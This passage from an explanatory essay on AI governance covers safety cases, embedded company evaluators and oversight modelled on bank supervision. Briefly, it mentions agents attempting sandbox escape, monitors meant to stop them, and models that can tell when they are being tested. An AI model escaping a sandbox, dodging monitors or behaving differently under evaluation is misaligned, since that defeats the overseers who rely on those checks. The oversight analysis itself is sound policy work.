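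The most demanding option is to require a company to present a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes four parts: the objectives the model must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. For a hacking test, the objective might be that no agent reaches an outside computer. The company could argue that the sandbox has no route to the internet and that a monitor would stop an agent that found one. Its evidence might be a week of failed escape attempts by a stronger model. The scope would be that sandbox as configured, so the case would no longer apply if an engineer changed the configuration.

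This makes the company responsible for proving that its model is safe, and lets it choose methods that fit the model. Until recently a company could simply argue that its model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It can't make that argument about hacking once the model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level. It then has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model wouldn't misbehave, and the evidence for the second claim is weak when the model can tell it is being tested.

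### What an evaluator inside the company can check

All these limits depend on facts that only the company has, such as when a training run began or how many chips it used. Embedded evaluators are meant to uncover these facts. In Amodei's September plan, the evaluators would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

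An evaluator with an employee's access could read the job logs and see whether a new model did any research during its 14-day wait. She could also find out whether the monitors were running during a test, or whether a manager had overruled a warning. An outsider can establish these facts about the company's conduct fairly reliably, but she can't show that a model is safe if nobody yet knows how to do that.

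Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for his plan. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank doesn't control its supervisor's pay. The supervisor's responses escalate in steps that everybody knows in advance, from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to actions such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no lab that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

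Evaluators have had real but limited access so far. METR had eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data but couldn't publish much of its best evidence, and OpenAI gave three investigators six days of access after the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies have promised permanent evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some. In each case, the company still decides what to do next.

Amodei's legislation would supply part of what is missing by letting a government agency block a model based on the evaluators' findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the labs needn't wait for legislation. The labs could pay evaluators from a common fund, so that no lab paid the people examining it. They could also sign a contract that let an outsider stop a short list of actions, which might include starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents work outside a sandbox.

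Those with the power to stop a company may not use it. The Swiss bank regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about the bank for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.
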